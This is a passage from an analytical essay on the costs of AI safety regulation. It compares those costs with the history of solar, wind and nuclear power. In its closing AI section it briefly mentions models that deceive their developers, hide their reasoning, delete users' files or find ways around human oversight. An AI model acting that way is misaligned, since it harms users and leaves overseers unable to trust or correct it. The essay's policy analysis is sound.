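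California's economists estimated that a risk assessment takes 120 hours in the first year, or $6,768 per firm at a blended wage of $56.40 an hour. They did not know how many of the 52,326 firms under the state's privacy act would have to do one, so they calculated the total cost for a quarter, half and all of them and averaged the results, which gave $207 million. For the rules on automated decisions, they estimated 240–360 hours of programming, or $21,874–32,810 per firm.

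Rinehart, who works at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, suspected that these figures were too low. He told three language models to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours themselves:

| Duty | Official estimate | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment, first year | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| Risk assessment, each later year | 18–36 | 40–150 | 150–240 |
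| Automated decisions, first year | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Federal reporting rule, first year | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) |

The models' estimates for later years are all higher than the official ones, which is at least a reason to check the official figures. For the first year, the models' estimates differ from each other almost as much as from the state's, and ChatGPT's estimate of the time needed for the automated-decision rules was lower than the economists'. None of the figures comes from a firm that recorded its hours. Models trained on similar text may also make the same mistakes about compliance work, so agreement between their estimates is weaker evidence than agreement among three experienced compliance officers would be.

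Rinehart's simplest criticism is more convincing. A small firm without its own specialists has to hire consultants, and at $148 an hour the 120 hours cost $17,760 instead of $6,768.

His ten-year totals look wrong, though. He puts the state's own estimate for risk assessments at $4–7 billion over a decade, but the yearly figures he quotes, $207 million in the first year and $31–62 million after that, add up to about $0.5–0.8 billion. His totals for automated decisions are also about ten times too large.

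Official estimates can be wrong in either direction. A 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found one paperwork estimate that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

### Why the same bill weighs more on a small firm

Much compliance work costs about the same however large the company is. Suppose a developer employs ten people at $300,000 each to meet a law's requirements and spends $2 million on outside lawyers and assessors, for a total of $5 million a year:

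| Annual revenue | Share spent on compliance |
|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.01% |
| $5 billion | 0.1% |
| $500 million | 1% |
| $10 million | 50% |

The European study shows the same pattern with less extreme numbers. Its authors treated about half of the cost of setting up and auditing a quality management system as fixed and let the rest vary with the number of employees. For a firm that starts with no such system and brings one high-risk product to market, their formula gives these costs in the first year:

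| Employees | Total cost | Cost per employee |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | €177,000–252,000 | €17,700–25,200 |
| 50 | €216,000–319,000 | €4,300–6,400 |
| 100 | €264,000–401,000 | €2,600–4,000 |

A firm with a tenth of the staff pays more than six times as much per employee. It still has to hire someone to run the system, which accounts for €62,400 of the total. Small firms at the study's workshop suggested sharing testing facilities and legal advice, which would replace some of the fixed cost with usage fees.

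SB 53 avoids most of this problem because its duties for large developers apply only above $500 million in revenue. The drawback is that costs jump at that threshold. If compliance cost $5 million, a company with a 20% profit margin would need $25 million in revenue above the threshold to cover it. Brookings reports worries that some firms will stay just below the threshold or restructure to avoid it. The jump seems unlikely to matter much to a company whose revenue is doubling every year, but it could matter to one growing more slowly.

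A threshold based on size also exempts small companies whose products are dangerous. The Commission refused to exempt small suppliers of high-risk AI, arguing that a small software firm can affect millions of people. It chose to reduce their paperwork instead, so they still have compliance costs that a company of the same size in California would not.

### Overlapping laws and lost investment

Critics say that the cost of any one law understates the burden on companies, which have to follow many at once. CSIS counts hundreds of AI bills introduced by American states in recent years. OpenAI and Google did not oppose SB 53, but both stressed that a federal law should replace separate state ones. Orgalim, which represents technology manufacturers in Europe, complains in *AI Omnibus is a missed opportunity for administrative clean up* (2026) that the AI Act adds a second or third layer of regulation.

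Frontier developers can probably reuse most of the work they do for one AI safety law to comply with a second, which limits the added cost. CSIS found that all nine frameworks it compared require developers to write a safety plan, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. A developer can meet both New York's and California's deadlines by reporting every incident within 72 hours and imminent dangers within 24 hours. Some differences between laws add costs, such as the compulsory outside evaluations in Illinois.

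The complaint is stronger for the much larger number of firms that use AI to make decisions about people. California's two privacy duties cost such a firm about $29,000–40,000 in the first year, according to official estimates, and Rinehart notes that Colorado's AI law and a proposal in Connecticut contain similar provisions. If nine more states passed similar laws, the total would rise to about $54,000–75,000 if each law required the firm to repeat a tenth of the work, or about $158,000–218,000 if each required it to repeat half. None of the estimates described here measures how much of the work firms would have to repeat.

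The evidence on lost investment is thinner. Mueller's projected drop of almost 20% is based on his estimate of compliance costs, so it has the same weaknesses. Some firms told the Commission's researchers that they might avoid high-risk products. Some venture capitalists told Brookings or others that they feared higher costs for the companies they fund, while other investors saw good governance as a sign that a company was ready to grow. All of these are statements of opinion or intention, not records of what anyone did. Europe's duties for high-risk AI do not apply until the end of 2027, so any effect so far would have to come from firms acting in advance.

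Waiting for approval may cost some firms more than the paperwork does. The Commission's study left out the profit a company loses while it waits for permission to sell. A French security certificate that the study used for comparison costs €25,000–35,000 and takes about three months. If an AI product would earn €20,000 a month in profit, a three-month wait would cost €60,000, about twice the study's estimate for a year of compliance.

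### Paperwork and safeguards

These estimates often combine the cost of documenting safety work with the cost of doing it. In the European study, record-keeping and information for users take 151 of the 343 hours. Much of the rest goes to work that could improve the product, such as testing whether it fails under attack. A hospital buying diagnostic software would want that testing even if no law required it.

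The gap between the cost of explaining safeguards and the cost of the safeguards themselves is much wider for frontier developers. SB 53 requires a company to explain how it reduces catastrophic risk but leaves most of the choice of safeguards to the company. Writing the explanation might cost a few million dollars. Screening conversations as Anthropic does adds about 0.8% to inference compute, or $8 million for every $1 billion spent on inference. A two-week pause in training could cost up to $235 million, according to the rough estimate given earlier.

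Whether those larger sums count as a cost of the law depends on what the company would have done without it. If Anthropic would run its classifiers anyway, SB 53 adds only the cost of documenting them. If a company would have switched its classifiers off to save money, but keeps them on because it and its rivals have to publish their safety plans, then the computing is a compliance cost too. In that case, any improvement in safety is also a benefit of the law, which is not included in a count of hours and legal fees.

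## How solar and wind power became cheap

People who expect AI safety to become affordable often point to solar power. In *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI*, AE Studio argues that clean electricity was expensive for decades, until research, government support and mass production made it cheaper than fossil fuels in many regions. Buyers then chose it to save money. AE Studio gives the example of Georgetown, Texas, a conservative city that switched to fully renewable electricity in 2015 because wind and solar offered lower and steadier long-term costs. AE Studio expects early investment to reduce any initial extra cost of AI safety in the same way.

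AE Studio says the cost of solar per watt of generating capacity in full sun fell from $100 in the 1970s to less than $0.30 today, but gives no source for either figure. The lower figure can only refer to panels, since a complete solar plant still cost about $0.67 a watt in 2025. The cost of panels has certainly fallen sharply, though. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) estimates that making a panel cost $29.07 a watt in 1980, $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012, all in 2015 dollars.

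### The experience curve

Forecasters often describe such a fall with an experience curve, in which unit cost drops by a fixed share each time cumulative production doubles:

C(x) = C₀ (x / x₀)^(−b)

Here x is the total amount produced so far, C₀ is the cost when that total was x₀, and b sets how fast the cost falls. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the fraction saved with each doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b).

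Panel costs have fallen by about 20% per doubling since the 1970s, which makes b about 0.32. Starting from $100 a watt, that rate gives these costs:

| Doublings | Growth in cumulative production | Cost per watt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | $80 |
| 5 | 32 times | $33 |
| 10 | about 1,000 times | $11 |
| 20 | about 1 million times | $1.15 |
| 26 | about 67 million times | $0.30 |

AE Studio's 333-fold fall therefore takes about 26 doublings, or growth of 67 million times. Solar could grow that much because it started from almost nothing. The world had 2,393 gigawatts of solar power at the end of 2025. Dividing that by 67 million gives 36 kilowatts, roughly what fits on the roofs of half a dozen houses. That is a believable size for an industry whose main customers were still space programmes.

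Early doublings of installed solar capacity were easy because little had been installed. The next doubling requires adding as much solar power as the world has installed so far. At the 2025 pace of 511 gigawatts a year, that would take nearly five years, and the doubling after it would take more than nine. Costs can therefore fall more slowly each year even if each doubling still cuts them by the same percentage.

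The learning rate also depends on what people measure. In *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026) estimate 34% for complete solar plants worldwide. At that rate, a 333-fold fall would take 14 doublings instead of 26. Their regional estimates run from 15% in Brazil to 49% in Europe. Europe's higher rate probably reflects the falling cost of the panels it bought from Chinese factories, rather than European builders learning three times as fast as Brazilian ones. Most of those factories' output went elsewhere, so it does not count towards Europe's total.

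### What made panels cheaper

The experience curve describes the fall in cost without explaining it. Kavlak and colleagues looked for the causes by writing an equation for the cost of a panel and filling it in for 1980, 2001 and 2012. In simplified form it is

cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + factory costs) ÷ (watts per panel × share of production that works)

A typical solar panel in 1980 turned 8% of sunlight into electricity, and manufacturers had to throw away a quarter of what they made. By 2012 efficiency had risen to 15.2% and waste had fallen to 5%. Those two improvements alone would have cut the cost per watt by 58%. Over the same years manufacturers cut the thickness of silicon wafers, the slices used to make solar cells, from 500 to 180 micrometres. The typical factory grew from 1 megawatt of panels a year to 1,000.

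Dividing the credit among these changes is harder than it looks, because their effects overlap. Suppose silicon costs $8 per watt. Halving the silicon in each panel would save $4, and so would doubling the panel's efficiency. Doing both brings the cost down to $2, which saves $6 rather than $8. Kavlak and colleagues divide the saving with

saving from one change = average cost × ln(factor of improvement)

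where the average cost is (8 − 2) / ln(8/2), or $4.33. Both changes are improvements by a factor of two, and ln 2 is 0.69, so each receives $3 of the credit and the parts add up to the whole.

The results for real panels were:

| Cause | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher efficiency | 24% | 12% | 23% |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 22% | 14% | 21% |
| Lower price of silicon | 18% | 3% | 16% |
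| Less silicon per panel | 15% | 8% | 14% |
| Larger wafers | 11% | 16% | 11% |
| Larger factories | 8% | 36% | 11% |
| Less waste | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Other factory costs | −5% | 4% | −4% |
| Total fall per watt | $24.99 | $3.00 | $27.99 |

No single invention made solar cheap, which may be why costs fell so steadily. The last column is a little misleading because it measures the decline in dollars, and almost 90% of that decline came before 2001, when panels were still very expensive. In percentage terms, the two periods are much closer, with costs falling by 86% in the first and 74% in the second. The 11% figure therefore understates how much larger factories helped make solar competitive.

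The team also sorted these causes by type of activity. It credited research and development with 59% of the fall, economies of scale with 22%, and learning by doing, meaning small improvements from repeating routine factory work, with only 7%. "Experience" is therefore a poor name for most of what happened, since making more panels in the same way would have made them only slightly cheaper.

These shares depend on judgements about how factories work. For 1980–2001, Gregory Nemet's 2006 study attributed 46% of the fall in panel costs to larger factories, compared with 8% in the study by Kavlak and colleagues. Nemet assumed that all of a panel's costs fall as factories grow, while Kavlak and colleagues assumed this only for costs other than materials. They also counted materials such as glass and metal paste, which Nemet left out. Both studies found only a small role for learning by doing.

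### How much subsidies caused

AE Studio's argument requires that someone deliberately brought down the cost of solar and wind power, because otherwise there is no policy to copy.

Governments supported solar mainly by paying for research and by creating customers, for example through feed-in tariffs, which guarantee producers a set price for each unit of electricity. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that policies that created customers caused 60% of the fall in panel costs between 1980 and 2012. This figure adds the shares from economies of scale (22%), learning by doing (7%) and half of the contribution of research and development (that half is about 30%). They included that half on the reasoning that companies do private research when they expect to sell something.

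The team assumed that private research produced half of the gains from research. It could not separate the results of private and public research, so it relied on evidence that the two had similar budgets. If private research had produced none of the gains, policy's share would be 29%, and if it had produced all of them, 88%. The team also attributed all of the market's growth to policy. If half of that growth would have happened without subsidies, the 60% drops to about 30%.

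A deeper problem is that cumulative production and time rise together. If cumulative production doubles every two years and costs fall by 10.6% a year, costs fall by 20% with each doubling, and a chart of cost against production looks like a perfect experience curve. But the chart would look the same if production had no effect and costs were falling only because materials science and electronics were improving everywhere.

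The two explanations have very different implications for subsidies. A subsidy might make production double every year instead of every two years. If production drives the cost down, the cost would fall to 11% of its original level after ten years of the subsidy. If only time matters, it would fall to 33%, the same as without the subsidy. Past data on cost and production alone cannot settle which explanation is right, so Kavlak and colleagues examined the panel itself.

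The findings support both explanations to some extent. Until the mid-2000s, solar manufacturers relied mainly on wafers that the computer-chip industry had rejected, and they borrowed its methods for growing and slicing silicon. Developments outside the solar industry account for 23% of the fall by the upper estimate, and solar subsidies had little to do with them. Subsidies mattered more for factory size, because companies build plants that make 1,000 megawatts of panels a year only if they expect to sell them. Larger factories were the biggest cause of the fall after 2001, so the case for subsidies as an explanation is much stronger for that period than for earlier years.

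Even a good breakdown cannot show whether the same research and factories would have existed if a few governments or entrepreneurs had decided differently. The 60% is best read as the share of the fall that came through market growth. It does not show how much of that market needed subsidies.

According to Dardour and colleagues, solar panel prices fell by roughly two-thirds between 2022 and 2024, mainly because China built far more factories than the market needed. China now has more than 90% of the world's solar manufacturing capacity, and its companies have often sold panels near or below cost. Anyone who fits an experience curve to prices from those years will overestimate technical progress, because part of the drop came from a price war.

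Buyers around the world got cheap panels, while Chinese manufacturers and their financiers bore some of the cost. These low prices may not last. Investment in clean-technology factories has fallen by about half since 2023, and panel prices outside China rose after China ended a tax refund on exports in April 2026.

### What solar electricity costs now

Panels are only part of a power plant, so energy analysts usually compare technologies by the levelised cost of electricity. This is the cost of building, financing and running a plant over its lifetime, divided by the electricity it produces. These are the global averages for new plants, in 2025 dollars per megawatt-hour:

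| Technology | 2010 | 2025 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | $408 | $44 | 89% |
| Onshore wind | $114 | $33 | 71% |
| Offshore wind | $208 | $78 | 63% |

More than 90% of the large-scale renewable capacity that started up in 2025 produced electricity more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant in the same market. AE Studio is right on this point. But China lowers the average costs considerably. Excluding China, solar costs $55 and onshore wind $51.

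The decline in solar costs has also stalled. The cost of solar electricity rose 0.6% in 2024, according to IRENA's *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2024* (2025), and did not change in 2025. Builders paid 6% less for new plants in 2025, but higher financing costs and slightly lower output offset the saving. Financing matters so much because solar plants need no fuel, so their owners pay nearly all the costs upfront. The cost of capital, which better panels do little to reduce, ranges after inflation from about 3% in the United States and Australia to more than 10% in the riskiest economies.

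Dardour and colleagues expect the cost of building a solar plant to fall from $667 per kilowatt in 2025 to $407 in 2030 and $351 in 2035. They began with experience curves, then adjusted them for costs that persist in particular regions, such as wages, permits and grid connections. They call the results indicative. The learning rate, which is the percentage by which cost falls each time cumulative capacity doubles, makes a large difference on its own. After two more doublings, a 34% rate would bring the cost down to about $290, and a 20% rate to about $427.

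The levelised cost does not reflect the time of day when electricity is generated. Solar panels produce power only during the day, and where there are many of them the midday price falls, sometimes below zero. A customer who needs solar power around the clock also has to pay for storage and extra panels. At good sites, solar with enough batteries to deliver steady power 95% of the time cost $54–82 per megawatt-hour in 2025. One project in the United Arab Emirates combines 5.2 gigawatts of solar with 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries to guarantee one gigawatt, at about $70 per megawatt-hour.

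The price of grid batteries has also fallen, by 95% since 2010 and by close to 30% in 2025 alone. Grid costs are harder to reduce, because transmission lines need permits and land as well as equipment. IRENA's *91% of New Renewable Projects Now Cheaper Than Fossil Fuels Alternatives* (2025) warned that new plants were becoming harder to connect and finance, particularly in emerging economies. Permitting delays, connection bottlenecks and the cost of equipment other than panels help explain why solar power costs $62 in the United States and $65 in Germany, but $36 in China.

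### Wind on land and at sea

Dardour and colleagues estimate that onshore wind has a global learning rate of about 25%, meaning that the cost of building a wind farm falls by about 25% each time capacity doubles. Capacity grew 6.7-fold between 2010 and 2025, or about 2.7 doublings, which at that rate should have cut the cost by 55%. The cost actually fell 59%, from $2,381 to $976 per kilowatt. A close match is to be expected, because they estimated the rate from the same kind of historical project data.

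The cost of electricity from wind power fell further, by 71%, because the turbines also improved. Longer blades and taller towers catch more wind, so the average new wind farm produced 36% of its theoretical maximum in 2025, up from 27% in 2010. Each kilowatt of capacity therefore yields a third more electricity, a gain that an experience curve based only on construction costs leaves out.

The cost of onshore wind has also levelled off, staying at $33–34 per megawatt-hour for four years. Turbine prices in China fell after 2021 because manufacturers had too much capacity and competed fiercely, but they rose by 2% in 2025. An index of turbine prices outside China rose 14% that year as manufacturers tried to recover from low profits or losses. Construction costs rose by 3–7% in India, the United States and Germany.

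Offshore wind has followed solar's pattern least closely. Its capacity grew almost 30-fold between 2010 and 2025, nearly five doublings, while construction costs fell by 48%, or about 13% per doubling. That is half the onshore rate, even though the turbines work in the same way. Since 2020 the global average cost of offshore electricity has barely changed, because falling costs in China have offset rising ones in Europe and North America. In 2025 the average for new European projects rose from $80 to $99 per megawatt-hour, compared with $141 in the United States and $49 in China.

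Part of the European increase may be due to which projects happened to finish that year, but construction costs there have been rising since 2023. Turbines, grid connections and finance have become more expensive, and there are too few installation ships and suitable ports. Auctions for new projects failed in Denmark, Germany and France.

Higher interest rates alone can make wind power much more expensive. For a European wind farm that costs $4,179 per kilowatt to build, averages 43% of its maximum output and repays its investors over 25 years, construction adds about $79 to the cost of each megawatt-hour if the cost of capital is 5%. At 8%, it adds about $104. An increase of three percentage points can therefore cancel the savings from learning over more than two doublings of cumulative capacity.

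Floating wind farms, which suit water too deep for fixed foundations, have lacked the repetition that makes a technology cheaper. Two early projects in Britain won contracts at $285 per megawatt-hour, against $120 for fixed turbines. An industry analysis that Dardour and colleagues cite attributes the high price to small, scattered and infrequent projects, which keep suppliers from building the same thing many times. No new floating capacity started up anywhere in 2025.

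Factories make solar panels by the million, and an improvement in one panel can spread to the next within weeks. An offshore wind farm is a large construction project at a particular site. Some AI safety work is like making solar panels, such as a classifier that a company runs on every conversation. Investigating why one model hides its reasoning is more like building a wind farm, because much of the work may have to be redone for the next model design.

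### Whether AI safety can follow the same path

Solar and coal plants supply the same electricity, so when solar became cheaper, buyers could save money by switching even if they didn't care about the climate. Safety measures are often added to an AI system instead of replacing it. If an unsafe system costs $100 to run and safety adds $24, experience can reduce the $24 to $1 or ten cents, but the safe system will still cost more unless the safety measure also improves the product or saves money elsewhere.

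Companies may keep a safeguard that adds a very small cost, since few would risk a scandal to save 1%. But they would still have some reason to drop it, so this kind of measure may never reach solar's final stage, where the market drives adoption and support can end.

AE Studio would reply that safety is part of the product. It argues that models which reliably do what developers and users want "are simply better products". This is a good answer when the buyer suffers from the failure, since a company whose coding agent deletes its files will pay for one that doesn't. It is weaker when the harm falls on somebody else. A customer gains nothing directly when a model refuses to help a stranger make a weapon, and is unlikely to notice whether the model would deceive its developers in some rare situation. AE Studio's comparison is therefore weakest for the catastrophic risks that worry many safety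 researchers most.

Progress in solar power was also easy to measure. Anyone can check what a panel costs per watt, and a meter records how much electricity it produces. Engineers knew whether they were improving, and governments could pay for results through feed-in tariffs, which a company would have struggled to collect for electricity it never delivered. AI safety has no comparable measure. One reader of AE Studio's post worried that AI companies would collect safety subsidies for work that only made their models more capable, and asked whether a government could tell the difference.

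Solar panels do the same job they did in 1980, but AI safety may be more like Cotton-Barratt's example of computer security, where the problem grows with the technology. That growth can cancel the savings from learning. Suppose the cost of each unit of protection falls by 20% with every doubling of experience. If each doubling also brings models that need 25% more protection, the total cost stays flat (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). If they need 50% more, the total rises by 20% per doubling, even though each unit of protection gets cheaper. AE Studio partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that greater capabilities can give models more ways to get around human oversight.

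Time is another concern, since panel costs took 32 years to fall from $29 to about $1. Another reader objected that AE Studio's argument depends on nobody building a dangerous superintelligent system before the investment pays off, an assumption the reader thought was false. Someone replied that they hoped there was enough time but didn't know, and that they thought the work was worth trying anyway.

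The comparison with solar may overstate the time problem, because software can improve much faster than factories. The computation required by Anthropic's classifiers fell by a factor of about 29 in about a year, slightly more than the cost of solar panels fell between 1980 and 2012. But this gain came from making a working method more efficient. Unsolved problems, such as checking the work of systems more capable than their overseers, don't yet have a working method to improve.

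The first reader objected to the hopeful reply, arguing that the time available to solve harder safety problems is not fixed. Cheaper solar panels don't make coal plants more powerful, but a safety technique that makes AI more capable could lead to dangerous systems sooner. AE Studio argues that companies will adopt such techniques because they increase capability. If that increase also shortens the time left for harder problems, a negative safety tax could raise a developer's profits and still leave everyone less safe.

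Partial adoption can also achieve less for AI safety than for clean energy. When solar replaces half the coal power in a country, it prevents roughly half the pollution, so slow replacement is more disappointing than disastrous. Coal still supplies nearly half of China's electricity, even though new solar and wind there are among the cheapest in the world. If nine out of ten AI developers adopt a safeguard against a catastrophic misuse, the tenth may still be enough to cause it. Low costs make it easier to persuade or force that last developer to adopt the safeguard, but they do not guarantee that it will.

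## Why nuclear power became expensive

American nuclear plants became more expensive as utilities built more of them, unlike solar panels, which became cheaper as factories made more. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, reports that American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. This history supports two opposed warnings about AI: that badly designed safety rules can price a useful technology out of the market, and that accidents and lost public trust can do the same.

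### The cost record

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) compared 107 American plants by overnight cost, which excludes interest during construction. It estimated a learning rate of −115%, meaning that the cost of a plant rose by 115% with each doubling of the country's nuclear capacity. Published forecasts had assumed that costs would fall by 1–10% per doubling.

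An average over many designs could hide savings from building one design repeatedly, so the team looked separately at the four standard designs with the most capacity. Costs rose for all four, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

As with solar power, capacity grew over time, so the −115% figure doesn't show that building reactors made them more expensive. Regulations, wages and public opinion also changed over the same years.

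Only two American nuclear projects started construction between the 1990s and 2020. The estimated cost of the two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia rose from $14 billion to $25 billion, or $11,000 per kilowatt, by 2020, and was expected to rise further. The owners of the other project, VC Summer in South Carolina, abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion.

France did better, and gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power. But Arnulf Grubler's 2010 study of the French programme found that construction costs rose there too. Berthelemy and Rangel found that costs fell when the same French firm built the same model several times, but that new designs raised costs. Both studies can be right if each move to a new design cost more than repetition saved.

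Costs stayed level in Japan between 1980 and 2011, and South Korea is the main exception to the general rise. AI Impacts estimates that construction in South Korea costs about a quarter as much as in the United States. If nuclear electricity costs $150 per megawatt-hour in the United States and construction makes up 80% of that, South Korean construction costs would lower the total to $60.

### Where the extra money went

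Indirect costs made up 72% of the increase in the cost of one unchanged Westinghouse reactor design between 1976 and 1987. These costs include engineers' and supervisors' salaries, temporary buildings and payroll taxes, but not the materials, equipment and labour that go directly into the plant. In 1988 an Energy Department database listed many reasons for the increase, including new safety rules, constant redesign, work that crews had to redo, rigid quality checks and low morale.

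Workers also became less productive. Over the same period, the amount of steel they installed per hour fell by 40% and the amount of concrete by 50%. Productivity was falling across the construction industry, but it fell five to six times faster at nuclear sites. The sharpest drop there came between 1979 and 1980, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

In interviews, workers said they were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because of poor management. They waited for tools and materials, worked in overcrowded areas or got in the way of other crews. Decades later at Vogtle and VC Summer, crews placed concrete 8–13 times more slowly than the rate in industry guidelines.

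To estimate how much of the increase was due to safety rules, Eash-Gates and colleagues examined the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure around a reactor. The cost of its materials and labour more than doubled between 1976 and 2017:

| Cause | Approximate share of the increase |
|---|---|
| Safety inspectors and quality checks slowing work on site | 30% |
| Other declines in performance on site, such as missing tools and low morale | 40% |
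| Research and design changes | 30% |

The containment building accounted for only 3–4% of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987, so the shares for a whole plant could be quite different. The first row also leaves out some safety spending. Westinghouse's newer AP1000 design, used at Vogtle, uses natural air flow to cool the reactor in an emergency, so operators have less to do. The design required a steel shell five times as thick, which was the largest cause of the cost increase after 1987. Westinghouse chose this design partly for safety, so the full share due to safety is probably above 30%.

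The thicker shell alone seems to account for more than half of the increase since 1976, but the figure for all research and design is only 30%. That figure is probably lower because it is net of savings from the cheaper steel and faster assembly that the new design also allowed.

### Rules that change during construction

AI Impacts considers rule changes during construction especially damaging. Suppose a new rule requires $50 million of extra steel in the walls of a $5 billion plant. If the builder knows about it in advance, the plant costs about 1% more. If the rule takes effect after the walls are built, engineers have to redesign them and crews have to tear out finished work while others wait. If the owner has borrowed $4 billion at 8%, a one-year delay adds $320 million in interest, more than six times the cost of the steel.

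If a strict rule stays the same, a company can order parts early, train its workers once and build the next plant from the same drawings. Frequent changes remove these savings even when each new requirement is cheap to meet. They also raise the cost of work that no new rule covers yet, because designers add safety margins in case the next rule is stricter.

Freezing the rules also has a drawback, since accidents teach regulators things they didn't know when they approved a plant. One compromise is to apply most new rules only to plants that have not started construction, with exceptions for serious dangers. But someone then has to decide which dangers are serious, often soon after an accident and under public pressure.

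### As low as reasonably achievable

American radiation rules have two parts, according to KIRO 7's *As Trump boosts nuclear power*. The first limits the dose people may receive, which is 100 millirem a year for the general public. The second, known as ALARA, requires operators to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" even below that limit.

ALARA is based on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that

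extra cancer risk = k × dose

where k is a constant. If the model is correct, halving even a tiny dose halves a tiny risk, so a reduction always has some benefit. The word "reasonably" has to determine when operators can stop.

Jack Devanney, an engineer who wrote *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop*, thinks regulators decide which safety measures are reasonable in a way that makes cheap nuclear power impossible. According to his *ALARA*, the Atomic Energy Commission proposed the idea of keeping radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" in 1971, and it became formal policy in 1975. Since then, he argues, regulators have treated any safety measure as reasonable if the plant can pay for it and still compete with other sources of power.

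Suppose coal power costs $50 per megawatt-hour and the first $10 of radiation protection at a reactor is worth its cost. The table compares a regulator who stops there with one who keeps adding requirements until nuclear power costs as much as coal:

| Reactor's cost before protection | Final cost if the regulator stops at $10 | Final cost if the regulator stops at coal's price |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | $50 | $50 |
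| $30 | $40 | $50 |
| $20 | $30 | $50 |

In the last column, an engineer halves the reactor's cost, but customers save nothing because the whole $20 is spent on extra protection. Investors then have no reason to pay for better designs, including safer ones. Devanney adds that the process does not reverse. Nuclear costs rose with coal prices in the 1970s, but regulators did not remove requirements when coal became cheaper after 1980.

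He supports this with examples of waste. At a laboratory in Idaho, a forklift dripped slightly radioactive water onto a road, and the laboratory had a half-mile trench dug to remove it. The new asphalt contained local slag that was naturally more radioactive than the material in the trench. He also reports that three Spanish reactors that normally had 850 employees ran with 120 during the COVID-19 pandemic.

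The argument is logically sound, but the evidence that regulators behave this way is weaker. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over from the Atomic Energy Commission in 1975, defines ALARA so that operators can weigh the cost of an improvement against its benefit to public health. Devanney's affordability test is therefore a claim about how officials apply the standard. Nuclear and coal costs could also have risen together in the 1970s because inflation and interest rates were high. Running a plant with few staff for a few months doesn't show that it could run that way for years, since some maintenance can wait.

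ALARA also concerns radiation doses, whereas much of the recorded construction spending went to redesign, supervision and idle crews. Devanney's mechanism might apply to safety rules in general, but the text of ALARA alone cannot explain most of the increase in cost.

### What other countries' costs show

Regulators around the world have adopted ALARA, including in countries that build reactors much more cheaply. Many of South Korea's reactors are based on an American design, so neither reactor physics nor the wording of the radiation standard can explain why the United States pays about four times as much as South Korea. Spain also applies ALARA, yet Devanney cites its plants as an example of lean staffing.

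Devanney could answer that regulators differ in what they consider "reasonable". A South Korean official might stop tightening requirements at a sensible point while an American one continues. That would still be an argument for changing how American regulators make decisions, and it doesn't show how much of the cost gap comes from experienced crews, steady orders and good management.

The comparison has its own weaknesses. Eash-Gates and colleagues note that China, Japan and South Korea have built reactors faster than the global median since 1990, but that independently checked cost figures are largely missing. South Korea had a scandal over counterfeit reactor parts in 2013. If poor checks on suppliers helped keep its costs low, some of the savings came with a risk that the construction figures don't include.

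### The American reforms

In May 2025 President Trump signed an order giving the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) nine months to propose a complete revision of its rules and 18 months to finish it. The order described the models behind the radiation rules as lacking a "sound scientific basis", according to the American Institute of Physics, and directed the NRC to consider fixed limits instead. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026), the NRC expected to have published 21 proposed rules by July 2026, with six final rules also on the way.

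The 18 months ended in November 2026 with the work unfinished. These are some of the main changes:

| Date in 2026 | Change | Status in November |
|---|---|---|
| July | Replace ALARA | Proposed |
| 22 October | Let companies reuse data from military and Energy Department reactor projects | Final |
| 3 November | Set deadlines for disputed licence hearings, usually within an 18-month schedule for the most complex | Final, for cases announced from 3 December |
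| 17 November | Narrow the work of the NRC's reactor safety advisory committee | Due to take effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives serious objections |

NRC chairman Ho Nieh told Reuters in September that the agency's overhaul of its rules would continue well into 2027 (Murphy 2026, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*). Companies designing reactors now must therefore plan around rules that are still changing, though most of the changes are meant to help them.

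The radiation proposal is more modest than the order suggested. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) reports that the NRC kept the linear no-threshold model because the evidence does not support a dose below which radiation is certainly safe. It also kept the main dose limits. Instead of ALARA, operators would follow measures that become stricter as workers' doses approach the limit. The NRC accepted part of the complaint about ALARA, saying its present standards allow too much subjective judgement and lead to overly cautious decisions.

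According to *NRC is (sort of) getting rid of "as low as reasonably achievable" standard*, the NRC expects the change to save all users of radioactive material, including hospitals and laboratories, only about $9.5 million a year. Even if the country's roughly 95 power reactors received all of it, each would save about $100,000 a year. This could mean that ALARA was never very expensive, or that the replacement is too similar to save much, especially since existing plants would not have to change their programmes. Savings on new designs would be a better test of Devanney's argument, but those reactors don't exist yet.

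Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, oppose the reforms. They argue that governments are loosening established radiation standards without a well-tested replacement, partly to supply electricity to AI companies. They also object that some of these companies invest in the nuclear firms that would supply them, which could put commercial pressure on safety decisions. Reactors often take ten to twenty years to develop, so the companies may not get power when they want it even with weaker rules. An accident under those rules could destroy trust in nuclear power and make it harder to replace fossil fuels.

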